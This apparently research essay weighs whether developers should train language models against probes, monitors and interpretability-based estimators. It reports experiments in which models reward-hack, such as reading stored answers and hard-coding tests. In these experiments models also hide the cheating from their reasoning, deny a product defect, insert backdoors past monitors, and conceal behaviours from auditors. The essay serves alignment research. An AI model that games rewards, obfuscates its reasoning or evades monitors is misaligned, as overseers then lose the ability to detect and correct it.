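If a fraction p of runs pass a filter, selection can multiply the frequency of any kind of model by at most 1/p, which is about 5.6 when p = 0.18. So if one run in a million produces a certain hidden mechanism, at most about 6 in a million accepted models have it. Gradient descent on the score has no such limit, because it can build a mechanism that unpenalised training would almost never produce.

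Choosing the best of n models makes any given kind of model at most n times as likely to be the result. But if the developers continue training from the winner, make new variants and choose again, the limits multiply. After ten rounds of choosing the best of eight, the limit is 8¹⁰, or about a billion. A mechanism with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising could in principle become the usual result, although only if each round favoured a step towards it.

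Bits give another way to express the same limit. Choosing one model out of eight conveys at most 3 bits of information from the score, so ten rounds convey at most 30. A reinforcement learning run with 10,000 pass-or-fail episodes could convey up to 10,000. Indirect selection therefore approaches training on the score when developers make many choices, base each one on the score, and keep building on the models they chose. MacDermott notes that researchers use the scores of earlier ideas to pick later ones and can overfit to a validation test, but that in practice this has caused far less trouble than overfitting to training data.

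*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* argues against repetition by analogy with evolution. In its example, a robot measures activity in the brain region responsible for anger and removes the angriest half of the population whenever the population exceeds a million. If the robot does this once, the people who remain really are less angry, but over many generations anger moves to a part of the brain that the robot doesn't measure.

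The difference comes from the task training between rounds of filtering. Suppose the developers start with MacDermott's accepted models, half of them good and half bad but hidden, and alternate between more task training and the same filter. In each round, task training turns 20% of the good models bad, because bad behaviour earns reward. One in ten of the newly bad models is hidden, and hidden models stay hidden.

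| Further rounds of training and filtering | Good models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 9% |

Task training causes most of the damage here. Without the filter, only about 5% of the models would still be good after ten rounds, so the filter helps a little. But without it, about 40% of the models would be visibly bad, and the developers would know something was wrong. With the filter, they keep only models that have passed every test.

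The same post therefore recommends using such a technique only once, with no capability training afterwards. Companies that build each new model by further training the last one would find this advice hard to follow.

Refitting the explanation doesn't remove the problem. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the programming-loophole experiments, expects that training against a repeatedly refreshed probe will eventually produce a model that no probe can read, because the training selects against being readable at all. An argument-finder that runs alongside training refits π constantly. This is harmless if nobody acts on the score. If developers use the score from each new fit to select models, the surviving models will tend to have bad mechanisms that no refit has found, though the pressure in each round is far weaker than that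 from a gradient.

### When training grades only the answer

Developers who keep an explanation detached will still train the model on its outputs, which could change what the explanation has to describe. Researchers can test this directly with written reasoning by penalising something in the final answer and checking whether it also disappears from the reasoning.

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports such a test with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the answer, but it also became rarer in the reasoning and disappeared completely in some runs.

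In a second puzzle, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the correct answer, so the model could succeed only by cheating, either by editing the program or by reading the stored answer from it. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, the model almost never used the phrase in its reasoning, but it kept reading the variable and did just as well.

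Avoiding one phrase hides little, so the researchers also had a language model judge whether the answer talked about reading the program. The judge never saw the reasoning. Early in training, the model's reasoning openly mentioned that it had seen the stored answer. Later, it went through the grid again as if it had not. The model kept cheating but mentioned it less and less. Its pass rate was 82.6% with the penalty, compared with 93.8% without it, and a run four times as long reached 87%.

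The researchers suggest two causes. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so if the reasoning avoids a topic, the answer is more likely to avoid it too, and training then reinforces both.

Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer removes the first cause. In the detector puzzle this sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs. One of the researchers proposed removing the second cause as well, by applying the answer's penalty only to the answer:

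update = (R_task + R_penalty) · ∇ log p(answer | reasoning) + R_task · ∇ log p(reasoning)

The reasoning would then earn reward only for solving the task.

*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* found that obfuscation can spread to new tasks. The researchers trained models on several kinds of reward hacking, holding out one of four datasets each time, and penalised either the reasoning or only the summary after it. Both penalties led to obfuscated reasoning on the held-out task.

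These are toy tasks, and Qwen3-4B may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer. A larger model might separate the two more clearly. In Google's comparison run, where the grader saw only the output, the model mentioned its hacks no less often. Spillover is therefore real, but its strength in frontier models is unclear.

The pressure should also be weaker for an argument π about the model's weights. The model doesn't write π, so a habit of leaving things out of its answers can't spread to π directly. But training on answers changes the mechanisms that π has to describe. Nobody has tested whether it removes the easily described ones first, which could happen if they also produce the answers that graders most easily recognise as bad.

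### Losing information without any penalty

Reasoning can become uninformative even if nobody penalises the reasoning or the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* describes two cases in which task reward alone caused this. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters had to solve hard maths problems, but the grader also accepted any negative number. The model learned to write out plausible working, with some correct steps, and then give a negative answer. In the second, it had to translate theorems into the proof language Lean, but the grader checked only that the result compiled, so a statement that asserted nothing could pass. In both cases, a monitor that read the reasoning became much worse at detecting the cheating.

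This is probably because neither trick requires intermediate reasoning. Task reward reinforces reasoning that helps produce a high-scoring answer, but once the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, nothing keeps the two connected.

Training a model to reason more briefly to save compute can do similar damage. The same researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. Median length fell from 886 tokens to 256, and accuracy stayed at about 45%. A language-model judge rated the text just as readable as before, but its score for whether the reasoning contained the steps needed to reach the answer fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale.

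In another experiment, a version of this model worked as a customer-support agent for a fictional company and had access to engineering data that sometimes revealed a product defect. It originally disclosed the defect 99.3% of the time. Researchers then trained it on documents saying company policy was to conceal defects, and afterwards on documents about a monitor that looked for concealment in its reasoning. Although none of the documents showed an example of disguised reasoning, the model denied the defect in 75.7% of cases and stopped acknowledging it in its reasoning. The monitor's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 72.8%.

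This suggests another way a detached explanation could affect training. If the training data describes what an argument-finder looks for, a model could learn something about evading it without receiving its score. However, the experiment shows only that a model can evade a reader of its own text, which is much easier than rearranging its own weights.

Measurements of how much a model's reasoning leaves out are uncertain. Researchers often add a hint to a question and check whether the model reports using it. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to exploit such hints while inventing other reasons for its answers. It got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so omitting the hint does not on its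 own prove concealment. Results also depend on the method used to judge faithfulness. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one method rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%.

The same kind of drift could affect an argument-finder. Ordinary training might produce mechanisms that are too hard to describe. Detaching the explanation would not prevent this, only remove the reward for making bad mechanisms in particular hard to describe. There would then be no special reason for the finder's mistakes to be concentrated in bad behaviour, so developers could learn something about its accuracy by checking it on harmless behaviour they can measure. If the explanation were used to penalise behaviour, good results on harmless behaviour would be much weaker evidence of the finder's accuracy on the penalised behaviour.

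### What to do after a warning

Developers can use a detached explanation to detect a problem, but not to fix it. In MacDermott's example, 82 of every 100 runs fail, and if no idea on the list works, filtering will never produce an aligned model. The developers eventually have to change something, and each possible response passes a different amount of information from the score to later training.

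| Response to a warning | What later training receives from the score |
|---|---|
| Stop, and don't release the model | Nothing |
| Discard the model and try another method | One verdict per run |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the task that rewarded the behaviour | The developers' knowledge that the task was faulty |
| Fine-tune on corrected versions of flagged cases | Which cases the finder can detect |
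| Discard flagged outputs during training | One verdict per output |
| Add the score to the reward | A number for every output |
| Add the score to the loss | A direction for every weight |

Repairing the task is attractive because it removes the reward for the bad behaviour, and obfuscation pressure depends on that reward. If the score begins to rise during reinforcement learning, developers can stop, check which tasks the model was training on at the time, and read its solutions. If a test was easy to cheat, they can fix it and any similar ones. This also removes the reward for hidden versions of the same cheat, even though they did not show up in the explanation. Loopholes that only hidden cheats exploit will remain, because nothing prompts the developers to look for them.

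Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of the old one. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* points out that this takes far fewer samples than reinforcement learning, so developers can check each one more carefully, and that the new model may never be rewarded for cheating. But some bad tendencies might still pass from the old model to the new one, especially if both started from the same base model.

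Another kind of repair doesn't use the monitor at all. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that makes their own outputs easier to predict. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and pair i earns

(1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average reasoning for that prompt. A second term limits changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that the model can't easily give its words a private meaning.

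In one test, a programming model had learned to cheat while hiding it from a monitor. The method raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead, to about the same length, raised detection to only 3.9%. With the compressed GPT-OSS-120B, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on difficult science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length.

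Almost two-thirds of the cheating in the programming tasks still escaped the monitor. But this training used no labels for bad behaviour or verdicts from a monitor, so it gave the model no information about what the monitor could detect. The closest equivalent for an argument-finder would be to reward a model for low total surprise without training on the anomaly score or the estimated rate of catastrophe.

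## When is a penalty worth the loss of an independent check?

Developers who don't train on an explanation may get a reliable warning of a problem but no reliable way to fix it. Training on the explanation may improve the model, but an explanation that looks good is then no longer strong evidence of improvement. Researchers have defended three positions on this choice. They agree that such training can teach a model to hide problems, and disagree mainly about how good the alternatives are.

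### Never train on the signal that finds misbehaviour

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should never train a model on an interpretability signal. They should train only on the model's output, he says, and not on any technique they use to analyse how the model produced it. Developers need those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and a model trained on them learns to defeat them.

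The case for a strict rule is that a penalty immediately improves the reading developers are watching, but they don't see its damage because the model has learned to evade the tool that would have revealed it. Mowshowitz adds that short-term incentives favour the penalty, since it makes a model look better and much of the long-term harm falls on other people. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum post that takes a more permissive view, quotes a similar warning from Bronson Schoen, who expects AI companies to assume that a useful technique causes no obfuscation until someone proves that it does. If he is right, judging each technique on its merits would in practice mean allowing most of them.

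Mowshowitz accepts that a penalty can work at first, and expects a model under light pressure to stop cheating because honest behaviour is easier to find than a way to fool the monitor. The model learns to fool the monitor when the pressure is much heavier. The monitor's readings look the same in both cases, so developers can't use them to decide when to stop applying the penalty.

Developers can't count on repairing the monitor afterwards. With the main retraining method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the monitor caught only 37.4% of one model's hidden cheating, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. Removing the limit on how far the model's outputs could shift raised detection to 54.5%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 20.1%.

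Mowshowitz thinks the rule is worth following despite its drawbacks. He argues that many important tasks would justify several times the compute if that made the model 10% more reliable. He also counts indirect uses of T as training on it. Taken literally, this would rule out most ways of acting on a warning, including fixing the faulty task that caused it.

### Train on some signals and hold others back

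*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* starts from Neel Nanda's argument that developers already train on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the behaviour they want, such as a judge's rating of an answer. Nanda sees no principle that makes this acceptable for outputs and forbidden for internals, so he thinks the choice should depend on evidence about each signal. The paper adds that proxies have worked fairly well so far. Its author considers current models helpful and honest in most situations, although they still cheat on some long tasks and oversell careless work.

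Training on a proxy reduces its value as a test, because a model trained to pass will usually pass whether or not it is good. The post therefore recommends training on some proxies and keeping others for evaluation. In a comment, Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that there is no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on reasoning, provided that developers keep at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He thinks written reasoning is the best candidate for that test.

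An Anthropic experiment described in the post suggests that several different detectors can be much harder to evade than one. The researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting subtle backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When it had to get past both monitors, it could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting one of them. This is encouraging because the training rewarded evasion directly. But current models are far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and might be able to evade both monitors.

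The author goes further, suggesting that with enough varied detectors, developers might safely train on all of them. A commenter objected that a held-out test is how developers would tell whether the model had become good or just harder to catch.

### Make the estimate the loss

ARC's position depends on a tool that nobody has built. Ordinary training can penalise only the failures that appear in samples, and the tool would have to estimate the failures that don't appear, accurately enough to train on.

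*Returning to ARC* explains why detecting those failures may not be enough. Developers who discover that a model is misaligned can put more effort into the usual methods, but more effort may no longer help. They can also slow down, which Christiano expects to gain them months or years rather than decades. He thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not delay uncontrollable AI by four years. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, so that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a model without it taking over.

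In the comments, Christiano contrasts two ways of making a model behave well in situations that training didn't cover. Developers can optimise performance on the training data and adjust things like the architecture or the order of the data, hoping that good behaviour carries over. Or they can define and optimise a loss that includes behaviour outside the training data. He prefers the second approach because it could work even if every competitive training method produced models that game their training. In that case, testing models and discarding the bad ones would never leave a good one.

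This argument requires an estimator that stays accurate under optimisation, so it does not support training on today's probes and monitors. Someone could apply Mowshowitz's rule to every existing tool and still want ARC to build an estimator that would be an exception to it.

### What would make each position right

Much of the disagreement depends on two quantities: how often ordinary training produces a good model, and how often a penalty reforms a bad one instead of hiding it. The table adds both to MacDermott's example, in which a test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. It assumes that a penalty makes every model pass the test, reforming some of the models that would have failed visibly and hiding the rest. It gives the share of these models that the penalty must reform to do as well as testing models after training and discarding those that fail.

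| Good models without a penalty | Good models among those that pass the filter | Average runs to get a pass | Share of visible failures the penalty must reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2.0 | 89% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 | 49% |
| 1% | 8% | 9.3 | 8% |

If ordinary training usually works, the filter is hard to beat and uses few extra resources. If it rarely works, even a poor penalty can match the filter, but that doesn't make the result trustworthy. In the last row, 92% of the models are still bad under either approach, and with the penalty all of them pass. If ordinary training never works, as Christiano fears it might not, the filter produces nothing, and developers need a method that corrects bad models.

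The probe experiments suggest that the reformed share can be close to 0% or 100%, depending on the detector and on whether the model can earn its reward honestly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results with continually refitted probes as evidence against a categorical ban. Two of these results concern how deeply the behaviour changed. On Mistral, training on the probes reduced harmfulness more than DPO did at the same level of general ability when both methods had fewer than 5,000 pairs of examples. A standard attack that removes a model's tendency to refuse raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models trained on refitted probes by no more than 0.07.

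That is good evidence that the penalty did more than disguise the behaviour, but weaker evidence that an independent check survived. The main test of monitorability used new probes fitted to the same kind of labelled data that had guided training, and many of the models' answers to harmful requests were broken text.

The middle position also depends on whether different detectors fail on the same models. Suppose 10% of models are good without a penalty, and a penalty on detector A turns 20% of the visible failures into good models. Out of 100 models, about 26 are then good and 74 bad, and all of them pass A. The developers have kept detector B out of training, and it passes 90% of good models.

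| Bad models that B also misses | Good models among those that pass B |
|---|---|
| 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 26% |

In the last row, B passes good and bad models equally often, so it adds nothing. If the developers held back both detectors and the two failed independently, 90% of the models that passed both would be good, but they would need about 11 runs to find one. With the penalty on A and an independent B, they would need only about three. Training on A lets them discard fewer models but leaves them less confident in the one they keep. Developers who can do only a few runs might reasonably accept this, but only if they know which row of the table applies to them.

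The value of a warning also depends on the problem it reveals. If a model cheats because a test is faulty, developers can repair the test without training on the detector. They may find nothing so specific to repair in a model that behaves well only while watched. For scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends not deploying the model. Christiano doubts whether developers could keep holding models back while their competitors continued.

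### Designs between detachment and a full penalty

Developers could penalise only some objectives and use the others for monitoring. Work by Kaufmann and colleagues, discussed in the same post, suggests a way to choose which to penalise. They classify a reward on written reasoning by whether it conflicts with the reward on the output. Their theory predicts that conflicting rewards make the reasoning harder to monitor and that unrelated rewards don't affect how easy it is to monitor. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning harder to monitor.

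Training on a score for overall explanation quality should be safer than training on an estimated rate of rewarded cheating, because the score conflicts with the task much less. Developers could also penalise ordinary cheating and use the estimated rate of catastrophe only for monitoring. The post favours a similar division, with training against careless work and reward hacking but not against scheming.

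Under ARC's current plan, this division would be less secure than it sounds, because a single argument π is supposed to answer every typical question about the model. The catastrophe estimate would rely on the same π as the penalty on cheating, even though its objective would be held back. If the penalty leads to mechanisms that π can't describe, the catastrophe estimate may fail too.

Continually refitting the finder makes it harder to evade with small changes, but may favour mechanisms that no refit can describe. The table compares these designs with the two extremes. Its entries for explanations of whole models are predictions, because nobody has tried any of these designs with a working estimator.

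| Design | Effect on behaviour | Remaining ability to detect failure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detached explanation | None until developers act on it | Highest, though repeated selection wears it down | The explanation itself, plus any discarded models | A warning may leave no useful response |
| Full penalty | Possibly large, even for failures too rare to sample | Low, unless the estimator stays accurate under optimisation | Some task performance and the use of the score as a test | Reform and hiding give the same reading |
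| Penalty on one estimator, with a second held back | Similar to a full penalty | Good if the estimators fail on different cases | Two estimators, and the discipline never to train on the second | Shared blind spots |
| Penalty with a continually refreshed finder | Better than with a frozen detector in probe experiments | Old explanations become unreliable, while new ones may still work | Refitting throughout training | Long training may favour mechanisms that no refit can describe |
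| Penalty on only some objectives | Mostly limited to the penalised behaviour | Good for the other objectives if they involve separate mechanisms | Weaker monitoring of the penalised behaviour | Hiding can spread through shared mechanisms |

### Why two estimators can miss the same thing

Holding back a second estimator, which looks like the safest option, is easy to overrate. A number-theory problem from the Alignment Research Center illustrates why. The Liouville function λ is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd count. To estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, a mechanistic estimator can compute λ for a million of them, add up the values and divide by 2³⁰. This treats the unchecked values as averaging zero and as unrelated to the checked ones.

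If λ were +1 for every number, an estimator that checked a million numbers would find +1 each time but put the average at about 0.001 instead of 1. A second estimator that checked a different million would give the same answer. Their agreement would come entirely from a shared assumption, so it would not confirm the estimate. ARC expects that whenever such an assumption fails, some argument would correct it, but this helps only if at least one finder discovers the argument.

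The three-flag model has the same problem. Training against an estimator that tracks pairs of flags produces a shortcut that fires on 1/4 of inputs, while the estimator gives 1/8. A held-back estimator with separate code, a separate search and different random seeds will also give 1/8 if it tracks only pairs. One that tracks all three flags together will give the correct 1/4. The second estimator's value as a check depends on whether it makes a different assumption about whatever it doesn't track, not on whether a different team built it.

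Even a better estimator may recover only part of the truth. In the nineteen-flag model, the shortcut fires on 1 input in 20, but an estimator that tracks pairs reports 1 in 524,288. Suppose the held-back estimator also tracks every group of three. There are 969 such groups, and the average product of the three flags in each is about 0.059. Together they raise the estimate to

(1 + 969 × 0.059)/524,288 ≈ 1/9,000

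This is still about 450 times too low, though it might reassure a developer who looked only at the second number. The two estimates would be equal if the flags were independent, but they differ by a factor of 58. Developers should therefore compare the estimates with each other as well as with a safety threshold. A growing gap during training would be a warning even if both estimates stayed low.

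A better backup would use a different kind of evidence, such as written reasoning, a record of how training built the weights, or direct tests of behaviour that is common enough to sample. These can also fail together. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* gave Qwen3-4B questions whose correct answers were random, along with a hint that revealed them. After training with a penalty on the output, the model still used the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning, even though the penalty did not apply there. Keeping a check independent can also greatly reduce performance. When the researchers used separate models for the reasoning and the answer and penalised only the answer, the reasoning remained about as easy to monitor as without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero.

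### Training against one auditing method

One proposed experiment would measure this trade-off directly. Researchers would take models with known hidden behaviours and several methods for finding them, train the models against one method, and measure how much less often the behaviour occurs and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining cases.

A fair test needs a control model that gets the same training without the penalty, since detectors can deteriorate even without it. It also needs a measure of the behaviour that doesn't depend on any of the detectors, and enough remaining examples of the behaviour to test the other detection methods. If a penalty reduced the behaviour to 2% of outputs, researchers would have to collect about 5,000 outputs to get 100 examples.

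If the behaviour persisted and the held-back methods failed along with the penalised one, the result would support Mowshowitz's rule. If the behaviour became much rarer and the held-back methods still caught what remained, it would support training on some signals and holding others back. ARC's position needs a harder test of whether the penalised estimate itself stays accurate, even for failures outside the training data and after a determined search for hidden mechanisms. Results with ordinary detectors would neither establish nor rule out that accuracy.

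*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable set of 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. Half learned only from answers that revealed nothing. The other half were also trained with a method called KTO, which used their own confessions as examples of what not to write. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour, using either chat alone or chat and one extra tool.

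Tools that read or alter a model's activations stopped helping on the models that were hardest to get a confession from, even though this training didn't target those tools.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessions | Effect of the activation tools on the investigator's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
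| Conversations | Good examples only | +0.9 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* tested another tool, which translates activations into text. On the models trained with KTO, the tool lost 93% to 100% of its signal in single-turn tests, depending on which activations it translated. One version recovered a weak signal in a test that ran over several turns.

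These results suggest that training against one kind of questioning can weaken tools that work quite differently. In comments on the forum post about *AuditBench*, one reader was surprised that training aimed at chat-based methods had hurt the activation tools about as much as the chat-based methods. Another replied that this is stronger evidence against the current tools than against the whole approach.

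But *AuditBench* differs from the proposed experiment. Its training penalised confessing rather than the hidden behaviour, and included examples meant to preserve that behaviour, so it can't show whether a penalty would have reformed the models. The success rates also depend on how well the investigator uses each tool. For example, a tool that steers models towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A lower success rate therefore doesn't always mean that the information has gone.

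The closest attempt so far is Aether Research's *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where the model could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers. They used six detectors. Two were linear probes, and the other four came from a weak and a strong language model, each reading either the output alone or the output with the reasoning. In each run they subtracted one detector's score from the reward and tracked all six.

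The researchers distinguished two ways a detector can fail. The first is evasion, in which a model's cheating gets lower scores than before. The second is degradation, in which cheating and honest answers get more similar scores, so moving the alarm threshold no longer solves the problem. They measured degradation by the gap between the two average scores, in standard deviations.

Training against different detectors had very different effects. The strong language model was very hard to evade, and training against it made most of the other detectors better at recognising cheating. Training against the weak language model degraded the probes. Training against a probe degraded all four language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, although the error bars were wide. Between probes and language models, the researchers could not have predicted even whether training against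 one type would improve or degrade the other.

One run against the weak monitor shows how a held-back detector can fail by accident. The model began repeating, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. The weak monitors then mistook cheating for honest work. The strong monitors still detected the cheating, but they also rated honest answers as more suspicious because those contained the same claims. The AUROC of the strong monitor that read both reasoning and output fell from 0.996 to 0.810. Both probes scored cheating and honest code about the same by the end.

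Models evaded held-back detectors more often than they degraded them, so new thresholds would often have restored a useful check, but setting those thresholds requires known examples of cheating. The researchers conclude that training on one kind of detector and evaluating with another will often be fine, but that developers should have a specific reason to trust each pair. Checking the held-back detector several times during a run can reveal a decline earlier, but if developers keep adjusting the training in response, they also start optimising against that detector.

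This provides some support for the middle position, but only from one small model in one programming environment. It also provides little evidence about activations, because the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model. All six detectors therefore depended only on the text, so it is less surprising that some failed together, as the language-model judges did in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

Nobody appears to have run the experiment with heuristic estimators, but a small version may already be possible. Researchers could train a small network to lower a cumulant-propagation estimate that uses only means and covariances, while a task rewards raising the quantity being estimated. They could keep a second estimate, which includes higher-order terms, out of training and measure the true value by sampling. If the second estimate followed the true value while the penalised one fell below it,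 the higher-order terms would provide a useful independent check. If both estimates fell below the true value, holding back a more detailed version of the same estimator would offer little protection.
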